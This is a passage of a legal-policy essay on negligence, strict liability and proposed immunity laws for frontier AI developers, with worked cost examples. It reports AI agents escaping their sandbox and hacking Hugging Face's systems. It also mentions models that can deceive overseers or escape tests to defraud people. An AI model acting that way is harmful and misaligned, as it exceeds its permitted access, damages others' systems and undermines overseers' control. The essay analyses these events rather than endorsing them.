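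Hugging Face would have a better claim than those businesses because the agents entered its own systems. If they altered or deleted files, a court might treat this as property damage. A start-up that lost sales because it could not reach its models on Hugging Face would probably recover nothing.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that courts relax this limit when a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would, for example by hacking. In July 2026 a Californian business owner sued OpenAI over defective confidentiality agreements that he blamed on ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026). The proposal would not cover a loss like his, because bad legal advice does not resemble a crime. Such a claimant would have to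 rely on other grounds, such as misrepresentation.

### The lawsuits over the hack

Hugging Face has the strongest negligence claim, but it has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power for cyber defence research and for complete records of what the agents did. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that he told CNN in August that talks were going well and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That concession would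 not have hurt a negligence claim, which does not require malice.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its statutes against unauthorised computer access. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness", a more serious allegation than carelessness. It wants an order barring OpenAI from knowingly causing such access again, which its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes would push the industry to change how it develops models.

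OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). LASST's first difficulty is standing, because it was not hacked itself. A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property, and LASST says it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public about the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the California Medical Association in 2023, but only for work separate from preparing the lawsuit.

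Four days before California's attorney general filed the state's case, nonprofits sued five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to freeze advanced AI development (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Federal officials are also conducting a consumer-protection inquiry. Neither LASST nor the state is suing for negligence, so their suits may end without a ruling on how much care a developer owes when it tests dangerous models.

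### A company's own policy in court

Courts have long used an industry's customs to decide what care is reasonable. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. But a company can be negligent even when it follows common practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case in which the owner of two tugboats was held liable for lost cargo because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings. Most tugs at the time had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Courts defer more to custom in medical malpractice cases, where doctors largely set the standard themselves.

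Courts also generally admit a company's internal safety rules as evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider the police department's driving rules. An organisation's safety rule shows that people who know the work considered the precaution it requires practical.

The rule does not settle the case, however. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, and that holding it to that standard would discourage companies from adopting ambitious rules.

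A framework is weaker in a negligence case than under SB 53 in one respect and stronger in another. OpenAI could admit that it had departed from its framework and still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care. However, a developer cannot escape negligence liability by editing its framework. If it deletes ten weeks of testing from the framework the day before a release, SB 53 no longer requires the tests, but a claimant can show the jury the old version as evidence that the company considered the tests practical and useful until they became inconvenient.

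Weak or vague wording also protects a developer less in negligence than under SB 53. OpenAI sets no standard for the strength of its sandboxes, which helps it under SB 53, but in a negligence case a jury can hear from experts about how other companies isolate dangerous tests. If all developers weakened their frameworks at once, a court could still find the whole industry careless under *The T.J. Hooper*, but a claimant would find it harder to prove that the missing precaution was feasible without a competitor's practice as evidence.

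A company can also acquire a duty by starting to protect people. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, someone who carelessly performs a protective service is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the danger or if the harm resulted from reliance on the service. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the Coast Guard had no duty to operate a lighthouse, but once ships depended on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

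This rule could apply to a developer that tells hospitals it screens their AI agents for dangerous actions and then turns off the screening without telling them. It fits a published safety framework less well. Most people whom a dangerous model might injure have never read the framework, so they cannot easily claim they relied on it. Skipping a promised test also makes the danger no greater than if the developer had never promised to test.

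### What injured users plead

Several people have sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, and they cite the company's safety practices as evidence. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. The family alleges that chief executive Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. They say this squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

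OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. Both sides are thus relying on the company's testing record. OpenAI also said that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which bears on causation. The family has to prove that a reasonably careful company would have tested for longer and that longer testing would have prevented the death. It does not have to prove that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework. No verdict or settlement has been reported.

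Later claimants have made similar arguments. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) contrasts Altman's public assurances about safety with the shortened testing and quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Florida's attorney general added negligence and strict liability to a ten-count lawsuit in June 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reports, and in September asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

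These cases give some support to the idea that a safety promise gains legal force once someone is hurt, but the claimants rely more on evidence that managers rushed a release than on a particular clause in a framework. The frameworks mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the injured users mostly complain about a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable person.

### The Hand formula

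Judge Learned Hand, who decided *The T.J. Hooper*, later put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. When a precaution reduces the probability without eliminating it, omitting the precaution is negligent if

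**B < (P₀ − P₁) × L**

where P₀ is the probability without the precaution and P₁ the probability with it.

Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 5% to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $50 million to $10 million, a saving of $40 million. Omitting the safeguard would be negligent because that saving exceeds its cost. If it cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, it would save $10 million, less than it costs, and a careful company could leave it out.

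For AI, nobody knows these probabilities well. If the developer's expert testified that the safeguard reduced the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, the expected saving would be $4 million and the omission would look reasonable. The claimant's expert and the developer's expert would disagree by a factor of ten, and the test results described earlier are often too ambiguous to show who is right. Juries seldom see a calculation like this. The court asks them how a reasonably careful company would have acted, and the formula is a way of thinking about that question.

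A company also won't necessarily take every precaution that the formula requires. The formula includes the whole expected loss, but a selfish developer considers only what it expects to pay. In the first example, a developer that omits the safeguard has a 5% chance of causing the loss. If victims would win their case with probability w, its expected damages are w × $50 million, so the $20 million safeguard is worth buying only if w is above 40%. Many of the obstacles to AI claims matter because they push w below that level.

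### Misuse, evidence and bankruptcy

A negligence claim is harder to win when someone other than the developer did the damage. If a criminal uses a model to write a worm, courts may treat the crime as an intervening cause that relieves the developer of liability, especially if the crime was unforeseeable. Safety frameworks weaken this defence, because a company that publishes a threshold for help with biological weapons cannot plausibly claim that it never imagined such misuse. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, so courts in different states may disagree.

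A warning about a particular user makes that user's misuse easier to foresee. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit for negligence and other claims by a woman who says she reported a user to OpenAI. She says the company acknowledged that her report was serious but did not restrict his account. The man was later arrested on charges that included communicating bomb threats. If her account is correct, OpenAI knew about a specific person, which is a much stronger basis for liability than general knowledge that some users are dangerous.

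Another obstacle is that the defendant holds most of the evidence. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to study the hack. OpenAI redacted parts of their report, although METR says the undisclosed redactions did not matter to its conclusions. Delangue was still asking for the complete records. A claimant whose case survives the early stages can demand documents and question employees under oath, which no watchdog can do, but to get that far the claimant needs enough evidence to make the claim plausible.

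Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" to help claimants with this problem. If a model behaves in a way that resembles a crime, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had been careful. He also expects courts to be flexible about causation, as they have been when manufacturers failed to give warnings. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if conduct is negligent because it raises the risk of a particular accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This would help someone harmed by a model that malfunctioned after a shortened test, but it would help less if the victim could not show which company's model a hacker used.

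The third obstacle is that a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Ramakrishnan argues that in this situation negligence gives developers a better incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a company must pay for all the harm it causes, so a large enough disaster will bankrupt it, and it gains nothing by making disasters beyond that size less likely or less severe. Under negligence, extra care may at least persuade a jury that the company is not liable.

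He illustrates the point with a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The first four columns below follow from his figures, assuming each cost is the total for that level of safety. The last column shows what the company itself would expect to lose under strict liability.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected loss of assets |
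|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic regime is the cheapest for the developer, at $10 million plus $50 million. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive regime instead. His figures support this for the advanced regime, but only if the developer thinks a jury will probably accept it as reasonable care. If basic safeguards offered no chance of escaping liability, the chance with advanced safeguards would have to exceed 60%.

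The company has no financial reason to adopt the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million and avoids a loss of at most $100 million. A court that applied the Hand formula strictly would still require it, because moving up from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected harm. Negligence law reduces the bankruptcy problem, but only greater company assets, compulsory insurance or direct regulation can remove it.

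### Whether liability rewards ignorance

A company might release a model even though a test revealed that it can deceive its overseers. If the model later causes harm, the test report is evidence that the company knew about the risk. This evidence makes causation easier to prove and may expose the company to punitive damages, which a court can award for reckless conduct on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of such liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He considers this especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on developers to discover what their models can do.

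Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about documentation. In *Catastrophic Liability*, they argue that a developer with good records can show that it acted responsibly, which lowers its exposure to liability and makes it easier to insure. Their main evidence comes from nuclear power, where Decker and Rauhut's research with judges, attorneys and insurers found that thorough documentation of a company's governance could significantly reduce liability. One of the four authors works at Hugging Face, though the paper predates the hack.

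The two arguments are partly about different companies. Records protect a developer that found a problem and fixed it, but harm one that found a problem and released the model anyway. A developer deciding whether to run a test does not yet know which it will be. Testing is attractive if the likely remedy is cheap, but a self-interested company may prefer not to find out if the likely remedy is a six-month delay.

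The nuclear comparison does not fully answer Ramakrishnan because reactor operators cannot choose to remain ignorant. Regulators inspect them, so in practice they can only choose between keeping good records and bad ones. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about cars and chemicals, whose manufacturers test partly because regulators can compel them to. SB 53 goes some way toward this for AI by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But developers design those assessments, so they can still avoid questions whose answers might cost them money.

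OpenAI's report on the hack illustrates how candour can create legal risk. The company published its account of the May and July warnings on 26 August 2026. Five weeks later, LASST alleged that OpenAI had known its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Atkins (2026), *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The warnings are the most obvious evidence for that allegation. Under California's evidence rules, a claimant cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so OpenAI could strengthen its sandboxes without admitting that the old ones were inadequate. But the rule would not necessarily keep its account of the earlier warnings from a jury.

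A developer might still disclose such facts to keep the trust of customers and regulators, or because it expects them to leak. Ignorance is also not a complete defence, because a claimant can argue that a careful company would have run the test. That argument is easier to make when competitors run the test. Liability therefore gives the best incentives where someone else has already decided which tests every developer must perform. Legislators could also create a safe harbour that gives developers legal protection in return for disclosure.

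### Strict liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil would remove the question of reasonable care altogether. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability because they remain dangerous however careful people are. He argues that negligence is too narrow for AI. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a large car. Similarly, a developer that had run all the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

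Ramakrishnan disagrees with this description of the law. He thinks a court can find that releasing a model was itself careless if the remaining risk was too high. He quotes a British judge who said, in a 1951 case about a stray cricket ball, that cricket should not be played on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A company that made this claim would risk punitive damages for having released the model.

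The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, published a model bill in July 2026 that would impose strict liability only for catastrophes. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm may come from one event or accumulate over 12 months. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and developers could not use contracts to pass the liability to smaller companies. A developer that released its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving modified versions.

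Under the bill, victims would not have to prove what happened inside a developer's laboratory, but it would not have covered the Hugging Face hack, which fell far below the threshold. The bill also applies to the harms most likely to bankrupt a developer. A company that had caused $200 billion in damage could not pay, and the bill's summary does not mention compulsory insurance.

Under strict liability, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that it followed its safety framework, and breaking the framework does not in itself give victims a claim. The developer would still have a reason to write a good framework, since preventing accidents would save it money. But Ramakrishnan thinks lawyers and compliance staff would lose influence, because they could no longer tell managers that following best practice protects the company in court.

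Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address the problem of bankruptcy. If an accident caused modest harm but could easily have become a catastrophe, the company would pay for the risk as well as the damage. He calculates that punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if 1,000 near misses occurred for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only 10 times that loss if 10 occurred.

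The hack looks like the kind of warning Weil has in mind, because a swarm of agents with more harmful goals could have done much greater damage. But a court basing punitive damages on that risk would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen, which would be difficult. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. If Hugging Face's provable loss were $5 million, an award based on a multibillion-dollar risk would probably not survive an appeal unless the courts gave great weight to the potential harm.

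### AB 316, the Senate draft and the EU directive

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, makes a smaller change. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) notes that defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and that it is unclear how courts will apply the ban.

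In the Hugging Face case, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from avoiding liability by saying that its agents had decided on the hack themselves. OpenAI could still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen this method of escape. The two arguments overlap, because the agents' independence is partly why the escape was surprising. AB 316 therefore does not make it any easier to prove that a developer was careless.

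In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would create a federal duty of care for the most advanced models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Ramakrishnan wants public bodies or independent experts to make sure that developers investigate risks properly, since liability alone may discourage them from doing so. Whether the bill would achieve this depends largely on who runs the safety tests, which negotiators were still disputing.

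The negotiators had not published a text, so its effect on victims was uncertain. A statutory duty could help them, because courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. But the draft would also override state AI laws. If the final wording displaced state negligence claims as well and allowed only federal officials to enforce the new duty, victims would be worse off than they are now.

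The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These provisions address the developer's control of the evidence more directly than anything in AB 316.

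A European family with a claim like the Raines' could use the directive, because it covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim compensation, the directive excludes purely financial loss, and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability if the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence makes the quality of an AI developer's testing relevant, even though the directive does not require proof of negligence.

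## Legal immunity in exchange for safety commitments

Fines and damages punish a developer that falls short of its safety commitments. Legislators can also offer protection from lawsuits to developers that meet their commitments. US law already shields doctors who review their colleagues' work and the organisations that discipline stockbrokers. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and policy writers proposed several such bargains for AI. The proposals differ mainly in what the developer must do to qualify for protection and who checks that it has done so.

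### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer that met certain conditions would not be liable for "critical harms" that its frontier model caused or materially enabled. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also come about in one of two ways:

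- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The second part of the definition makes the immunity narrower than some press accounts suggested. If criminals directed a model in an attack on a power grid that caused $2 billion in damage, the victims could sue the developer as before, because people were in control. Oddly, the numerical threshold means that if a nerve agent made with a model's help killed or seriously injured 99 people, the victims and their families could sue the developer for negligence, but they could not if it killed or seriously injured 100.

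The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so the bill would excuse a developer that was merely careless. The developer must also have published a safety and security protocol, which is essentially a safety framework, and a transparency report summarising its risk assessments when it released the model.

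The bill required the developer to follow its published protocol only until the model's release. The developer must have "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release" of the model, so skipping a promised test before the launch would forfeit the immunity. The protocol also has to describe how the developer will monitor its model for critical harm, but a developer could stop monitoring a day after the launch and keep its immunity, unless a court found this reckless.

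The protocol can also be vague. It needs only a "high-level summary" of the developer's methods, including an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer may take if a model crosses a threshold. Because the developer doesn't commit to taking those actions, it can hardly violate that part of the protocol. A developer could also skip both the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

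Another provision treats a developer with a similar protocol as compliant if it agrees to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code of practice or signs a testing agreement with a federal agency. Read literally, the provision would not require that developer to show that it had followed its own protocol. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU code in 2025, so they may already have met this condition.

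SB 3444 would also have given developers more reason to avoid learning about dangers. Victims could no longer have argued that a careful company would have run a test the developer omitted, unless the developer had promised the test or had been reckless in omitting it. But victims could still have used a report that revealed the danger to prove recklessness, so a developer could have protected itself by promising few tests and learning little.

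### The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice praised the approach for reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology (Quartz, 2026). Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework. SB 3444 would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Niedermeyer's argument supports uniform rules but does little to justify immunity, because Illinois could have accepted the documents that developers prepare for other states without releasing those developers from liability.

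Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). This was an exaggeration, since the bill left developers liable for smaller harms and for recklessness. Anthropic preferred another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

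Two law professors also criticised SB 3444. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that when a company carries on a highly dangerous activity, the law typically ignores its state of mind, and that proving a developer intentionally caused harm would be very hard. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI, objected that the bill would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

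Weil is right about the requirement. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish similar documents, and SB 3444 treated a developer as compliant if it followed a substantially similar framework law in another state. A developer that obeyed California law might therefore have received immunity in Illinois without doing anything more for safety.

The bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Five days later, the House unanimously passed SB 315, the audit law, which both companies supported and which gives injured people no new right to sue (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026).

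### Dean Ball's private certifiers

Dean Ball, the policy writer who defends SB 53's flexibility, had proposed a more demanding bargain a year earlier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern the misuse of a technology with so many uses, just as someone defrauded over the telephone cannot sue the phone company. People can use AI for much of what they do with their intelligence, so a developer that had to pay for every misuse of its model would be liable for a very wide range of conduct. Ball also argues that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them, and that claimants would tend to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame.

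The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because a phone company usually cannot tell that a caller is planning a fraud, whereas AI developers already run classifiers that recognise and block some dangerous requests. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit use among the safeguards that developers should adopt. His concern about unpredictable verdicts is more persuasive because few courts have ruled on what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

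His alternative works as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. A developer can choose a body and apply for certification.
3. The body audits the developer once a year.
4. While it is certified, the developer is immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
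5. The body can withdraw the protection if the developer violates its standards.
6. The commission can revoke the body's own licence if, for example, it ignores violations. Every developer that it certified then loses protection.

SB 3444 lets the developer write its own standard, and nobody checks compliance until after a catastrophe. Under Ball's proposal, an outside certifier writes the standard, and a developer can lose its immunity before anyone is hurt. Deleting a promise from its own safety framework would not help the developer, because its immunity would depend on the certifier's standard.

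Ball leaves several kinds of claim open. A developer remains liable for harm from its own use of a model, and he gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and defrauds strangers. Hugging Face could therefore still sue OpenAI over the July hack. Claims under consumer protection, civil rights and environmental statutes would also survive, so California could still have brought its Unfair Competition Law case. The immunity does not cover ordinary corporate accidents, such as injuries at the developer's offices, and it does not protect a developer that acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

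The proposal also sets no minimum level of harm, so in this respect it protects developers more than SB 3444 would have. A pensioner who lost her savings to a swindler using a certified model could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence. Courts would also have to decide what counts as misuse. In the Raine case, OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, while his family blames the product itself. Under Ball's rule, the outcome could depend on whether the court found that he had misused it.

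### California SB 813

A similar idea reached the California legislature as a bill in 2025. The organisation Fathom proposed the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his paper.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions of the bill. In the first version that dealt with AI, the attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model caused personal injury or property damage, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence and could have defeated the claim by proving that the model was certified when the injury occurred. The only exception was for intentional misconduct, so the defence would have protected even reckless developers. It would also have applied whether or not someone else had misused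 the model.

Legislators soon replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had exercised reasonable care. A claimant could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This gave developers little extra protection, because a claimant in a negligence case has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The certificate would not have prevented a trial, though it might have helped the developer persuade a jury.

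By January 2026 the bill no longer contained the presumption either. It now provided for a state commission and called the certifiers independent verification organisations. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an intermediate version would have had the commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The legislature dropped the commission and both standards before passing the bill.

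Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for choosing verification organisations. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market fee, provided it does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. The audits defined in the act assess a company's internal controls for complying with state law, whereas those in an earlier version assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum safety requirements. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

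The final act gives developers no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption of care. It contains two provisions on liability. Failing to meet a standard under the act does not in itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The second provision resembles how courts ordinarily treat industry standards in negligence cases. A developer can show the jury that it commissioned an audit, and the claimant can argue that the audit was superficial or that the developer ignored its findings. The act therefore makes audits somewhat easier to use as evidence, but it gives developers that want protection from lawsuits little additional reason to commission them.

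### The RISE Act

US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would protect AI developers from liability when licensed professionals, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use their products to serve clients. If a client lost a case because their lawyer relied on a precedent that a model had invented, the client could sue the lawyer but not the developer.

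To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and the specification of the model's intended behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures, and update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

The argument for this arrangement is that a professional can check the model's answers and already owes the client a duty of care. Unlike the victims under SB 3444, the client usually has someone else to sue, who often has malpractice insurance. But even a careful professional will miss some errors. If a model misread a scan in a way no competent radiologist would have noticed, the radiologist would not be negligent and the developer would be immune, so the patient would receive nothing.

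The RISE Act encourages disclosure more than safer design. A developer could qualify for immunity by documenting a known weakness without fixing it, though hospitals that read the documentation might buy a better product. The bill also has little bearing on most of the dangers that safety frameworks address, because people who build weapons or attack computer networks are not normally professionals serving clients.

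### What immunity is worth

A developer will pay for immunity only up to the damages it expects to avoid. The yearly value of full immunity is

**V = p × q × L**

where p is the yearly chance of a loss, q the chance that a court holds the developer liable for it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and a 20% chance of being held liable if it does. Immunity is worth 0.01 × 0.2 × $10 billion, or $20 million a year. If the safety commitments cost $50 million a year, the developer will decline the bargain. It would accept if the chance of liability were 80%, which would make immunity worth $80 million a year, and it would break even at 50%.

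Immunity can persuade developers to take costly precautions only if they would otherwise face a credible risk of liability. The obstacles that claimants face in negligence cases, such as the developer's control of the evidence, reduce that risk and make immunity less valuable. Legislators who want to use immunity as a reward may first have to make claims easier to win.

An immunity deal can also require too little of the developer. If SB 3444's paperwork had cost $1 million a year, immunity from the same risk would have been worth that price to a developer whose chance of liability was above 1%. Such a developer would have accepted readily, but the state would have received only $1 million worth of paperwork in return.

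Whether the public gains depends on how much the safeguards reduce the danger. In the next example, safeguards costing $50 million a year reduce the chance of the $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.4%, and the chance of liability is 80% with or without them.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected yearly cost | Expected yearly harm | Harm left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, ordinary liability | $80 million | $100 million | $20 million |
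| Safeguards, ordinary liability | $82 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| Safeguards, immunity | $50 million | $40 million | $40 million |

Under ordinary liability, the developer saves $2 million by omitting safeguards that would prevent $60 million in expected harm. It adopts them in exchange for immunity. Accidents then become much rarer, but the victims' uncompensated losses double, from $20 million to $40 million.

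The example assumes that courts treat careful and careless developers alike, as they would under strict liability. In a negligence case, the safeguards would also help the developer's defence. If they halved the chance of liability to 40%, the developer's expected cost with safeguards but no immunity would fall to $66 million a year. It would then adopt the safeguards without being offered immunity, so granting immunity would save it a further $16 million a year but prevent no additional accidents.

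Immunity is also worth less to a company that could not pay the full damages. A developer with $50 billion in assets might face a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, and an 80% chance of being held liable if it happened. Full damages would average $160 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so immunity is worth $40 million a year to it. SB 3444 offered immunity only for very large harms, where damages are most likely to exceed a developer's assets.

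Even valuable immunity may not make a developer keep its promise if nobody checks whether it does. In the earlier example, a developer gained $60 million by skipping ten weeks of testing. Suppose immunity is worth $80 million a year. Under SB 3444, the developer would lose it only if a catastrophe happened and the breach was revealed in court. If the chance of both happening were 50%, the expected cost of the breach would be $40 million, so skipping the tests would be profitable. Under Ball's proposal, an audit might have a 90% chance of catching the breach. If the certifier then withdrew the immunity for a year, the expected cost would be $72 million, and the developer would run the tests.

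### Victims, lenient certifiers and ageing standards

The most obvious objection to immunity is that victims bear the loss. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be impossible to find or have no money. Ball replies that the tort system compensates people badly. He cites estimates that about half of the money awarded in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program.

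That programme works because it pays people from a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines. Ball's outline contains no such fund, so his comparison supports adding one. In the table above, the developer's cost falls by $30 million when it accepts immunity and adopts the safeguards. The developer would still gain from the bargain if it paid a yearly levy of slightly less than $30 million, which would cover almost three quarters of the expected harm.

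Certifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so losing one as a client could cost a certifier a large part of its income. California's ban on fees that depend on results prevents the most direct form of this pressure, but a dissatisfied developer can still hire another certifier the following year.

Ball's safeguard is the commission's power to revoke a certifier's licence. If one company's poorly supervised model causes major harm, the certifier's other clients may all lose their immunity, which gives careful companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers. This power may be hard to use if a single body certifies most of the industry. Revoking its licence would expose careful and careless developers alike to liability, so the commission would face great pressure not to do so. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and reserves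 it for serious misconduct. Smaller sanctions, such as fines or making a negligent certifier pay its share of the damages, would be easier to use.

Revocation may also come too late for the people whose injuries prompted it. Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, the developer's protection depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, so revoking the certificate afterwards would have helped only people injured later.

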